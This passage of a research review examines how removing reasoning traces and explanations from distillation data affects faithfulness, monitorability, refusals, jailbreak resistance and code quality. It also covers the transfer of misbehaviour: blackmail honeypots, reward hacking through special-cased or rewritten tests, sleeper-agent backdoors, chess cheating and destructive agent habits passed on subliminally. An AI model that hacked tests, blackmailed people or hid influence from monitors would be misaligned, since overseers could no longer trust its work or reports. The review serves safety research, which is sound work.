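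Most of the decline came from less consistent answers. When the researchers asked the models the same question ten times, changes in the faithfulness score correlated strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) but only weakly with changes in length (0.46).

The diabetes task shows how this happens. Before training, Olmo predicted diabetes almost entirely from a patient's glucose level and named glucose as its reason. After training with a medium target length, its traces were just as readable and still named glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably. Agreement among repeated answers fell from 99.4% to 83.5%, and the faithfulness score fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

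Monitorability held up better. The researchers gave the models information about a user's views, and a monitor that read only the trace tried to detect whether this had influenced the answer. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards catching real influence and avoiding false alarms, no model with shortened traces scored more than 0.08 below its original. A model can mention a user's politics in one sentence, so even a short trace has room for it.

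Medical questions with a misleading suggestion, such as "most of your colleagues believe that A is the correct answer", were harder to monitor. Most models' scores fell by 0.1 or less, but at the shortest target length every model's score fell by more than 0.2. Qwen3-4B's score, for example, fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

The influence often stopped being visible in the traces, in two ways. Among Qwen3-8B's responses that gave the suggested answer, the monitor judged that 40% of the traces left out the suggestion, up from 6% before training. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the suggestion but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion the model had reached on medical grounds. These cases rose from 11% to 37%.

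The amount by which training shortened the traces predicted the loss better than their final length did. Olmo with the shortest target wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B with a hard limit, but Olmo scored 0.49 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83. An auditor therefore can't judge a trace's value from its length alone, and needs to know how the model reasoned before training. Lewis-Lim and colleagues didn't test agents that take long sequences of actions, where there may be more to hide.

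### When answers depend on written steps

Whether a model relies on its trace also depends on whether it can solve the task without one. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) tested 25 models on a puzzle in which four letters start in numbered boxes and then swap places up to 24 times. The models wrote down the full arrangement after every swap. Without writing it down, even the capable models did no better than chance on puzzles with four or more swaps.

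In a task that involves tracking swaps, Xin replaced one arrangement in the model's written steps with a wrong but possible one and let the model continue. The smallest Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion parameters, gave the answer implied by the edit 16–18% of the time, compared with 97–100% for the 14-billion-parameter models. Much of this difference arose because small models often couldn't track the swaps even without an edit. But among models that could do the task, larger ones still followed the edit more often when Xin counted only problems where the original steps had been correct.

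This seems to conflict with Lobo and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 relied on its steps less than smaller models did, but the difference in tasks likely explains it. GPT-4 could probably answer many of the exam questions without written reasoning, whereas no model in Xin's study could track several swaps without writing them down.

Further training made little difference to reliance. From 4 billion parameters upwards, Qwen3's base and fully trained versions differed by no more than three percentage points on problems where their original steps were correct. Since Qwen's developers used distillation to train the smaller models, this is mild evidence that a model's answers can still depend on its written steps after distillation. It doesn't show what removing traces would do, because Xin trained no students. The prompt also included worked examples and the models ran with reasoning mode off,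 so the result applies to steps written in the visible response.

Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, reach a less favourable conclusion about distillation. They replaced a model's reasoning with random reasoning to see whether the answer changed, and separately added a misleading statement such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong option. Ideally, the answer should depend on the reasoning and not on the misleading statement. Models trained by reinforcement learning with checkable answers came closest to this ideal, while distilled reasoning models often had the same flaws as ordinary instruction-tuned models.

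For DeepSeek-R1, the result depends on which text a tester changes. Randomizing R1's trace lowered its accuracy on addition only from 99.6% to 99.4%, but randomizing the reasoning in its visible response lowered it to 27.8%. The trace may still have been useful. The researchers kept the visible reasoning fixed when they changed the trace, so R1 could still read the correct steps in its response, and those steps may have come from the original trace.

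Distilled models are often smaller than models trained by reinforcement learning, and Xin's results suggest that weaker models rely less on their reasoning steps. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Fu and colleagues also found that the link between reasoning and answers grew stronger during reinforcement learning. They didn't compare answer-only distillation, and their distilled models had learned from long traces, so the weak link they found in those models can't be attributed to missing traces.

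## Removing explanations and comments from the visible answer

A student that writes no trace may still give reasons in its visible answer. Many of the answer-only students described so far learned from such explanations, because the researchers had deleted only the trace. Deleting the explanation too leaves only an action, verdict or block of code, and the student has to infer the reason for it.

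Suppose a teacher model refuses to falsify a performance report. It might have refused because falsifying records is dishonest, or because a memo in the prompt said that anyone who did so would be fired. A refusal without an explanation is consistent with both reasons. A student that learns the second reason will stop refusing when the prompt has no such memo.

### Reasons for declining to misbehave

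In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to make Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 behave better in "honeypots", fictional scenarios that give a model a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one, an employee is about to shut the model down, and the model can blackmail him with emails that reveal his affair. The score is the percentage of runs in which the model misbehaves, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

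The researchers fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which Claude declined the unethical option in scenarios similar to the tests. Sonnet 4's rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

They then used context distillation to get better responses. The most effective added instruction was for Claude to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception, and leave final decisions to people. The resulting responses discussed ethics and values more, and training on them cut the rate to about 3%.

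| Training data for Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour on honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, ordinary good responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, responses with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same method with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users, responses not rewritten | – | 19% |

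Claude's thinking was turned off for all these datasets, so the "reasoning" in them is explanation in the visible response. The results therefore concern the removal of visible explanations rather than the deletion of a reasoning trace.

Kutasov and colleagues compared responses Claude wrote with and without an added instruction. They didn't test deletion alone, which would have meant removing the ethical discussion from the better responses and training on what was left. The instruction could have changed what Claude did as well as how it explained itself, for example by making it report problems more openly. The ordinary responses also contained some reasons. In a published sample, Claude refuses to sabotage a rival system because doing so "would compromise my integrity". The fall from 15% to 3% therefore came from giving more and better reasons, along with whatever else the instruction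 changed. The number of transcripts doesn't explain the fall, since the researchers got similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each dataset.

In the advice dataset, the user, not the model, faces the dilemma. One user, who runs cybersecurity for a power grid, asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. Nearly all of Claude's response is explanation. Claude declines to name a threshold and explains what the user should find out first, such as why an earlier automated response cut power to 47,000 customers.

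Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of honeypots. The advice-trained model also did best overall on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour, which suggests it had learned more than how to pass the honeypot tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved more often than later models.

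But explanation alone didn't produce this improvement. In the last step of making the advice data, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and rewrote the response to fit it better. When the researchers skipped this step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time, barely less than before training. The unrewritten responses were also advice, and Claude had been told to follow the constitution when writing them, so they presumably gave plenty of reasons. The advice those reasons supported seems to have mattered more than whether the response gave reasons at all.

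### Deleting the reason from a refusal

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, come much closer to a pure deletion test. They had Llama-3.3-70B put 256 responses to harmful requests into a standard form of one refusal sentence followed by at least two sentences of reasons. They then made one version without the reasons and another without the refusal sentence. They mixed each version with 1,024 ordinary instructions and responses and used it to train four base models.

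The tests included direct harmful requests and jailbreaks, which are harmful requests worded to get around a model's safeguards. They also included harmless requests that look harmful, such as "How do I blow up a balloon?" The table shows the percentage of requests that two of the models complied with. A good model has low scores in the first three columns and high scores in the last two.

| Model and training responses | AdvBench (direct) | MaliciousInstruct (direct) | Jailbreaks, average of four tests | XSTest-Safe (harmless) | OKTest (harmless) |
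|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusal and reasons | 2 | 2 | 21 | 39 | 41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasons deleted | 3 | 2 | 25 | 48 | 44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusal deleted | 2 | 6 | 20 | 71 | 60 |
| Mistral-7B, refusal and reasons | 1 | 0 | 16 | 49 | 55 |
| Mistral-7B, reasons deleted | 5 | 1 | 27 | 56 | 53 |
| Mistral-7B, refusal deleted | 4 | 6 | 15 | 75 | 77 |

Deleting the reasons made little difference on direct harmful requests, which both models still refused at least 95% of the time. But both models became easier to jailbreak. Their compliance rose on all four jailbreak tests, with Mistral's rate on WildJailbreak going from 16% to 33%. A developer who tested only direct requests would see almost no loss of safety. Similarly, the label-only student in the 2023 film-review study did well on ordinary reviews but badly on edited ones.

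Kim and Kim focus more on the opposite deletion, which removes the refusal and keeps the reasons for it. Models trained on the reasons alone answered far more harmless questions than models trained on the complete refusals and resisted jailbreaks equally well, but they complied with slightly more of the direct requests in MaliciousInstruct.

The refusal sentence is a problem partly because its wording never varies. When the researchers put "Thank you for asking!" at the start of every reasons-only response, Llama's compliance with harmless questions fell to 44% and 46% on the two tests, almost as low as with the refusal sentence. Replacing the refusal sentence with 15 differently worded ones raised compliance to 55% on both tests. A fixed opening is easy to learn, and the model seems to associate it with surface features such as the word "blow".

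The models were better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones when the training data gave specific reasons for refusals. One version of the data named the act, as in "Counterfeiting money is illegal", while another referred only to "this kind of behavior". Llama answered 80% and 72% of the harmless questions after training on specific reasons, compared with 66% and 60% after training on generic ones, but it also complied with slightly more harmful requests (4–5% instead of 2–3%). A developer who shortens explanations to a generic sentence may therefore lose much of their value even without deleting them.

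### Reasons in documents and in the trace

An explanation doesn't have to appear beside an action to affect how a model behaves. Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents that Claude wrote about its constitution, in the style of blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. They added fictional stories about AI systems that behave well, with narration that gives the character's motives. The stories weren't specifically about blackmail. After this and some ordinary chat training, the blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% after the chat training alone.

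Models learned the constitution's contents less well when the researchers turned the same documents into questions and answers. The researchers suggest that models get most of their factual knowledge from documents during pre-training, and learn from chats how to use it. Models that answered open-ended questions about the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, so they had probably done more than memorize the text. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

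Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their methods add up, but they didn't test whether such documents can replace explanations missing from demonstrations. Even if they can, an outside developer who distils Claude from its answers would usually not have Anthropic's training documents.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes training the company's o-series reasoning models on written safety rules, with the reasons placed in the trace. A model first receives a request with the relevant rules, then writes a trace that refers to the rules, followed by an answer. OpenAI removes the rules from the prompt and fine-tunes on the trace and answer, so the student learns to recall the rules without being shown them. OpenAI then applies reinforcement learning, using a reward model that has access to the rules.

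In OpenAI's example, a user asks in a simple cipher for a payment method that the police can't track. In the trace, the model decodes the message, consults the policy on illicit behaviour and decides to refuse. Its visible answer is a one-sentence apology. If a developer deleted the trace, the record would contain only an encoded question and an apology, without the rule that connects them. Deleting traces would not affect Anthropic's advice data, because those records have none and all the reasons are in the answer.

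OpenAI argues that earlier methods used safety rules only to produce training labels, so models had to infer the rules from examples. It reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o at resisting jailbreaks and at answering harmless questions. This is weak evidence for the value of traces in the training data, because o1 also reasons before it answers and differs from GPT-4o in other ways. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a later version of the method. The training target is still the trace and answer, but the model now chooses among three kinds of response instead of only complying or refusing.

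### Training on code without comments

Explanations in code are usually comments. In *Code Needs Comments*, Song, Guo and colleagues (2024) continued pre-training Llama 2 7B on three versions of the same collection of Python files: one with all comments removed, one with the original comments, and one with extra comments written by a model. Training used 40 billion tokens for each version. The scores are the percentage of short programming problems solved, either on one attempt or on at least one of ten.

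| Training data | Share of text in comments | HumanEval, one attempt | HumanEval, ten attempts | MBPP, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 12.3 | 23.7 | 20.8 |
| Comments removed | 0% | 16.5 | 34.2 | 19.0 |
| Original comments | 21.9% | 17.1 | 39.1 | 20.4 |
| Comments added | 32.6% | 23.2 | 38.8 | 29.2 |

Removing the original comments lowered the HumanEval score on a single attempt only slightly, from 17.1% to 16.5%, a difference of one problem out of 164. With ten attempts, the score fell by about five points. The comparison may understate the value of comments, because uncommented files are shorter. The same 40 billion tokens covered the uncommented collection about 2.4 times and the original about 1.9 times, so the model trained without comments was trained on more code.

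Adding comments helped much more on a single attempt. But the added comments came from a version of Code Llama trained on examples by GPT-4. Code Llama is much better at programming than Llama 2, so Llama 2 was also learning from stronger models. When Song and colleagues trained Code Llama itself on the commented files, it scored 39.0% on HumanEval, compared with 33.5% after training on the same files with only their original comments. On MBPP it scored slightly lower with the added comments, 43.0% against 44.8%. Some of the benefit therefore remained, at least on one test, when the comments didn't come from a model better at programming than the one being trained.

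Ordinary code comments are often poor, which may be why removing them does so little harm. In *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing*, Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues (2026) found that only about a fifth of the Java methods in their data had comments, many of them short or uninformative. They removed all the existing comments and had GPT-3.5 write five one-sentence comments for each method, covering what it does, why it exists, how it works, how to use it and what properties it has.

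They then trained two small models to repair faulty methods, with and without these comments, and tested each model both ways. The scores are the percentage of repairs that exactly matched the original developer's.

| Model and training data | Tested without comments | Tested with comments |
|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+, no comments | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| CodeT5+, comments | 2.8 | 9.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, no comments | 5.6 | 7.9 |
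| DeepSeek-Coder, comments | 5.1 | 12.8 |

Models trained with comments did far better when the test also included them, and slightly worse when it didn't. So training with comments taught the models to use comments, but didn't make them better at fixing bugs without them. By contrast, Hsieh and colleagues' T5 students were trained on rationales and still benefited from that training when they gave only a label. The difference is probably because the T5 students had to produce the rationales themselves. In the bug-fixing data, the same comments appeared before both the faulty and repaired methods, so a model could copy them.

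The gains also depend on unrealistically helpful comments. GPT-3.5 wrote them after seeing the repaired code, so they could reveal part of the repair. Vitale and colleagues chose this design to represent well-documented code, and say it can't be used as it stands to fix real bugs. Comments about how the method works influenced the models most, and they are also the most likely to describe the missing line.

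### Whether the student writes comments of its own

These two studies measured whether the student's code was correct, so they don't show whether a student trained on uncommented code stops writing comments. That seems likely, because every record would lack comments and such a consistent pattern would be easy to learn, but a student that commented heavily before training might still write some.

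*Talking to Itself While Coding* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used prompts, without training any models, to study how much models depend on their own comments. A comment can work like a short reasoning trace inside the visible answer, since the model writes the code that follows with the comment in its context. But many models evidently don't depend on comments. On LiveCodeBench, a competitive programming benchmark, one model devoted 0.1% of its output to comments and reached 81.0% accuracy, while another devoted 71.4% and reached 81.5%.

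Pan and colleagues told 14 models not to write comments. Ten showed no significant change in accuracy, and the other four got worse. Gemma-4-E4B-IT fell from 53.7% to 39.2%, and GPT-5.4-Nano fell from 59.6% to 46.1%. The three models with the largest losses normally wrote a block of comments before their code, and Pan and colleagues infer that they relied on it. A student trained on uncommented code might lose less accuracy, because it could learn another way of working from thousands of examples. It might also lose more if the training data gave it nothing to replace the planning in those comments.

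Whether comments help depends on their content. The researchers had stronger models write comments describing a solution, then placed these at the start of a weaker model's answer. When the stronger model's own solution was correct, its comments raised the weaker models' accuracy by 17.2 percentage points on average. Comments about a different problem lowered it by 20.8 points.

Even a small error in the comments could remove their benefit. On problems the stronger model had solved, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 53.6% to 70.8% with correct comments, but fell to 48.2% when a model altered the algorithm's name or one key step. Shuffling the lines preserved about two thirds of the average gain. This suggests that the comments worked mainly as separate hints and didn't need to form an argument, much like the shuffled rationales that helped Wadhwa and colleagues' label-first students.

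Asking the weaker models to write similar comments themselves recovered at most 24% of the gain, and three of the four didn't improve significantly under any prompt. Teacher-written comments can therefore contain knowledge that a student can't produce on request. Pan and colleagues think closing this gap will probably require training. An obvious approach is to keep a strong teacher's comments in the distillation data, but they didn't test this.

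### What a reviewer loses

Reviewers can't detect some faults in code without a statement of what the code should do. A reviewer who sees `days > 30` in a test for late bills, with no comment, can't tell whether the programmer meant `>=`. Vitale and colleagues give a similar example, a one-line function that sorts a list of words. It is correct only if capital letters should affect the order.

Comments also usually help in experiments where models review code for faults. *Fine-Tuning Code Language Models to Detect Cross-Language Bugs* (2025) trained models on data with and without comments to detect bugs in programs that combine several languages. It scored how well each model separated faulty programs from sound ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most models improved with comments, including GraphCodeBERT, which rose from 0.745 to 0.790. Some got worse, such as CodeQwen1.5-7B, which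 fell from 0.571 to 0.547 but was close to chance in both cases.

*Inside Out* (2025) summarizes an experiment in which models wrote substantially worse tests for existing code when the comments were incorrect, while missing or incomplete comments had little effect. It also describes an experiment on understanding long programs, in which most models did better after the comments were removed.

Jiang and colleagues' medical student model learned to give expert-sounding explanations that contained more errors than before. A coding model that learns to write comments by imitation could do the same, and a reviewer might then accept faulty code because the comment above it describes what the code should have done. Removing comments from the distillation data would avoid that risk, but it would also deprive reviewers of accurate comments about what the code is meant to do. We can't say which effect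 is larger without an experiment on human reviewers.

### Insecure code and the reason for writing it

Code alone can also teach a student model something about the kind of assistant that would write it. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to give insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests. The models then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

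*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reprints one of the training records. A user asks for help with a script that fetches alerts from a web address and should accept only approved addresses. The assistant replies with uncommented code and no explanation. The code checks each address against a pattern meant to allow only the company's own sites. But the pattern contains an unescaped full stop, which matches any character, so it would also accept a site called "evil-mycompany" that an attacker could register.

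Without an honest comment warning the user about the flaw, or a mistaken one making it look accidental, the reader has to guess whether the assistant was careless or malicious. A student model trained on thousands of such records has to make a similar inference from a consistent pattern of flaws that the user didn't request and the assistant didn't disclose.

Betley and colleagues' controls show that the reason for writing the code matters. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes and re-examines them. One control dataset paired the same requests with secure code. The other had exactly the same insecure responses, but each user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither dataset made models broadly misaligned in the original tests.

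In the educational dataset, the student learned to predict the same tokens as in the insecure dataset. The stated purpose was only context in the user's message, yet it changed how the student behaved elsewhere. Betley and colleagues explained that an assistant helping a teacher needs no bad intentions to write insecure code. Deleting the users' reasons from this dataset while keeping every response would turn a fairly harmless dataset into one that causes broad misalignment.

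Stating an educational purpose in the training data limited where broader misalignment appeared but did not eliminate it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the educational data, then asked it general questions in a message that mentioned preparing materials for a class. It gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, but almost never did so when the message didn't mention a class. Models trained on secure code stayed close to zero in both cases. GPT-4o, trained on the same educational data, gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the class prompt. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) also reports some misalignment when the prompt mentions teaching a cybersecurity class, and finds that the educational models still write insecure code about as often as models trained without the stated purpose.

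None of these datasets tests the effect of comments directly, because the secure control changes the code and the educational control changes the user's request. A direct test would add comments to the insecure code and change nothing else. Comments that disclosed each flaw might prevent emergent misalignment, since the student would learn from an assistant that warns its users, while comments that falsely called the code safe might make the misalignment worse.

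The closest test removed reasoning traces rather than explanations in the visible answer. Dubiński and colleagues had Qwen3-32B deliberately answer trivia questions wrongly, using an instruction that presented this as a game. They trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on 6,000 of these exchanges, with or without Qwen's reasoning traces. They then gave the trained models the same instruction and asked general questions unrelated to trivia. The models trained with traces gave misaligned answers 3.1% of the time, compared with 6.3% for those trained without them.

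The researchers suggest that a trace can contain an innocent reason for the wrong answer, such as that the user wants one, so the student is less likely to learn that it is a liar. But they tested every model with its thinking turned off, which resembles the stripped records more than the full ones. This type of misalignment is stronger when a test resembles the training data, so the models trained on traces may have behaved better partly because the test was less like their training data.

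Deleting the traces also left most of their apparent benefit in place. In an earlier run, the researchers trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on wrong answers that Qwen wrote without reasoning first, and the misalignment rate was 18.4%. The rate was only 6.3% when Qwen had reasoned before answering, even though that reasoning was removed from the training data. The researchers think the empty tags left in the stripped records may have had some effect. Reasoning first may also have changed Qwen's visible answers, in which case deleting the traces would not have removed all of their influence.

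## Whether deleting reasoning also deletes the teacher's unwanted tendencies

Deleting a badly behaved teacher's reasoning and keeping only answers that pass a check may not make its outputs safe to train on. This would work if the bad tendency appeared only in the reasoning, but it can also appear in the answers or shift their wording in ways no reader would notice.

### Honest code after thoughts of cheating

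Reward hacking means scoring well on a test by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025) tried to cause it with training data that contained no examples of it. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with visible test cases, one of which was incorrect. An honest program fails the incorrect test, and a hack passes it by adding a special case.

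The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing its solution, and it hacked 28% of the time. They sampled ten responses to each problem and kept only honest ones. They inspected many of these by hand and caught two or three hacks that a judge model had missed, which left 146 records. They then removed the instruction from the records and trained GPT-4o-mini on them, which is a form of context distillation.

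The trained model hacked significantly more often than before on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers left the instruction in the training data, the hack rate fell. The model trained without the instruction hacked nearly as often as one trained entirely on hacks. However, this comparison makes the second model look better than it should, because its training data still contained the instruction, so it could learn to hack only when told to.

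The 146 records included the traces, half of which mentioned the test cases. An intention to pass the tests appeared in 32% of the traces, and 20% mentioned that a test was wrong. In one record, the task is to return the smallest of three numbers, but a test expects 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. The trace mentions the mistake and the possibility of adding a condition to get around it, but the final code is the correct line, `return min(x, y, z)`. A student trained on this record learns to predict the thought of cheating as well as the honest code. The researchers conclude that training on such thoughts increased hacking even though every record ended with honest code.

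To check whether the effect was specific to GPT-4o-mini, they trained other OpenAI models on the same records. GPT-4o hacked more than before training, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started with high hack rates, hacked less. But every model hacked more than a copy trained with the instruction left in, so at least part of the effect transfers between different models. The effect probably comes from something readable in the records, although the experiment can't show whether it comes from the traces or from readable features of the code.

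Deleting the traces would separate their effect from that of the answers. ariana_azarbal and colleagues agreed with a reader that answer-only training would be a valuable control, but they hadn't tried it, and no later study seems to have done so on this data. The closest test is the trivia experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, where students trained without the traces were misaligned more often, perhaps because the traces had excused the wrong answers. In the coding data, the answers are good and the traces contain the bad idea, so deleting the traces could easily have the opposite effect.

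An older comparison did use outputs with the reasoning removed. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues studied Claude models that misbehaved only when a particular cue appeared. The misbehaviour persisted after safety training more often in models trained on outputs that a model had reasoned about first, even though that reasoning had been deleted. But the two training sets came from different sources and apparently also differed in length, which could explain the result. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication with two Llama models that found the opposite, and its results also varied with the model and other training choices. The comparison therefore gives little support to the idea that students learn a teacher's motives from outputs with the reasoning removed.

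### Cheating that remains in the answer

Deleting reasoning traces can't help much when the answer itself contains the bad behaviour. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) turns the Countdown number puzzle into a coding task. The model receives one file for its solution and another that tests the solution. It can solve the puzzle, or it can alter either file so that a wrong solution passes.

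The teacher, OpenAI's o4-mini, occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution. The researchers collected about 16,000 of its responses, which included summaries of its reasoning, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. Keeping only passing responses is a common way to clean distillation data, but responses that cheat successfully also pass. About 1.2% of the remaining responses, or fewer than 200, contained cheating.

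They then trained students on these records, followed by reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the test. Without distillation, only two of eight models had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Immediately after distillation, the students that had resisted still almost never cheated. But several started cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eventually cheated on 96.3% of problems. A developer who tested that student right after distillation would have seen little sign of the problem.

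Other students were more resistant. Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated at all, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. To see whether the smaller models needed more examples, Khalifa and colleagues built datasets of 2,000 records in which 5%, 10% or 20% contained cheating. All three small models they tested learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, and they generally started sooner with more contamination:

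| Student | Cheating after reinforcement learning, 5% contamination | 10% or 20% contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | about 80% | about 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | about 40% | about 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | about 19% | about 45–52% |

The 5% dataset had 100 cheating records, fewer than the original dataset, yet Llama-3.2-3B cheated far more after training on it. The proportion of bad records seems to have mattered more than their number, at least for this model. The Qwen2.5-3B results are harder to interpret because its instruction-tuned version reached about 60% through reinforcement learning alone, and the test had no dataset with 0% contamination.

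The distilled Qwen2.5-7B model nearly always cheated by rewriting the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that discovered cheating on its own changed the puzzle's target number instead. This suggests the student learned a particular way to cheat from the records, though the two models also differed in size.

Deleting the reasoning summaries would have left the altered tests in place, because they are in the code, though Khalifa and colleagues didn't train a student on the code alone. Checking the arithmetic against the original puzzle would have removed every cheating record. Even that might not be enough, since the GPT-4o-mini experiment shows that a teacher's honest answers can come with reasoning that encourages cheating.

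### Traits carried by unrelated data

Some tendencies pass to a student through data unrelated to them. Alex Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning in 2025. In one experiment, a teacher told to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student trained only on those numbers also came to prefer owls. The effect appeared in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models and Qwen2.5-7B, though in Qwen only for a few animals. It occurred when teacher and student started from the same base model, but not when a GPT-4.1 teacher wrote numbers for a Qwen student.

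An instruction to love owls changes a model's internal state, which slightly changes the probability of every token. Suppose it raises the chance of continuing a number sequence with 412 from 2.0% to 2.3%. No reader could detect this, but a student trained on thousands of sequences learns to match many such shifts. If the student started as the same model as the teacher, the easiest way to match them may be to reproduce the internal change that caused them, which also makes "owl" more likely. A different model can match these shifts through changes unrelated to owls.

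Liking owls is harmless and easy to produce with a prompt. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested more complex traits, using teachers and students from the same Qwen base model. Some students were trained on the teacher's text, while others were trained to match the probabilities the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next tokens.

| What the teacher did | What the student trained on | Result from text | Result from probabilities |
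|---|---|---|---|
| Counted letters accurately | Answers to unrelated instructions | 44.1% correct | – |
| Answered in French if the prompt contained a female name | Number sequences | French in 8.5% of such cases | French in 23.5% of such cases |
| Predicted the outputs of a small random network | Lists of words and unrelated answers | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Cheated at chess | Number sequences | – | Cheated in 58.3% of games |

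The most worrying result comes from chess, where the model faced an engine that it could beat only by tampering with the game. Before training, it tried to cheat in 10.9% of games. Students trained on numbers from ordinary teachers, or from teachers altered at random, cheated in at most 7.3%. The cheating teacher passed its tendency to its student even though the training records contained no reasoning to delete. It wrote its numbers with thinking turned off, and a filter removed everything except numbers and separators.

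Students learned less from text than from probabilities. A student needed 4.5 million records to learn the French rule from text and 90,000 to learn it from probabilities, though the two experiments used different kinds of teacher. The random-network scores measure how much of the variation in the network's outputs the student could predict, with 1 being perfect. The text-trained student learned only the right output format. A developer who has only a teacher's text therefore faces a smaller risk, but some risk remains. In the letter-counting experiment, the student's accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control student trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6%.

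The researchers also trained Nemotron-3-Nano, which has a different base model, on the letter-counting teacher's answers. It scored 9.5% on letter counting, compared with 9.3% for its control. Nemotron reached 80.9% when trained directly on letter counting, so it could learn the skill but didn't get it from the unrelated answers.

### Filtering traces and agent records

Subliminal learning can also occur through reasoning traces that look clean. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026), teachers with an animal preference wrote traces for school maths problems. The researchers removed traces that mentioned the animal or ended in a wrong answer, then trained students that shared the teacher's base model. They measured how likely the students were to name the animal when asked for a favourite.

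That probability rose by an average of 3.32 percentage points across five models, compared with a fall of 0.17 after training on neutral traces. Most of the average came from Gemma-3-4B, which rose by 13.32 points, while the other four models rose by 0.32 to 1.07. These figures are averages over the course of training, because preferences often rose and then fell. Many students still had the preference when the questions were replaced with paraphrases.

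A more successful method left the data unchanged and kept the student close to its original self early in training. Yanagisawa and colleagues used the loss

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda D$$

where *D* measures how far the student's token probabilities have moved from the original model's. They set *λ* to 1 for the first of three passes through the data, then gradually reduced it to zero. The average rise in preference fell from 3.32 points to 0.85, and the gain in maths accuracy fell only from 23.0 points to 22.2. Applying the penalty late worked less well, since by then the student had already picked up some of the preference. This method doesn't require the developer to know what the unwanted trait is, but it can also suppress things the developer wants the student to learn. Llama-3-8B lost about seven points of its maths gain.

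Bad habits in an agent's actions are harder to filter out than animal names because they can take many forms. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) trained students on filtered records from a teacher that preferred destructive actions. A second check, in which a model audited the data, removed only one of 1,200 records. That record contained an explicit purge command that the keyword filter had missed. Transfer of the habit averaged 41.8% over three training runs with the audit and 35.5% without it. The increase is probably noise, because removing that single record moved one student from 8.8% to 27.8%.

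In the same study, ordinary imitation could easily be mistaken for subliminal learning. When the teacher preferred reversible actions, its student chose them in 82.7% of trials, compared with 1.0% for the baseline. But the filter had removed only destructive actions, so the student may have just copied the reversible ones left in its training data.

Students can become misaligned even when training uses none of the teacher's text. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026), students wrote their own responses, and a misaligned teacher supplied only the probability it would have given to each token they wrote. These students became more misaligned than students trained on the teacher's text. This kind of training has no teacher reasoning to delete, but the teacher's probabilities still shape every update.

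### How fragile the hidden signal is

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that this route is unreliable. They repeated the animal experiments while varying the number of weights LoRA adds. Transfer was usually strongest at intermediate numbers and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. If this holds generally, subliminal learning may pose little risk to a company that distils by updating a whole model.

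*Beyond Owls* doesn't answer this objection, because all its students were fine-tuned with LoRA. The original GPT results don't answer it either, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

The effect also depends on the prompt. One Qwen student, trained on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, named wolves in 50.4% of responses when tested with its training system prompt, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. The original model's rate was 8.9%. Nief and colleagues treat this dependence on the prompt as further evidence of fragility, but it also makes the trait easy to miss. They trained another student with a system prompt that identified it as ChatGPT. It named wolves 97.9% of the time with that prompt and 0.9% of the time with Qwen's default prompt, so an auditor using the default would have concluded that it had a weaker preference for wolves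 than the original model.

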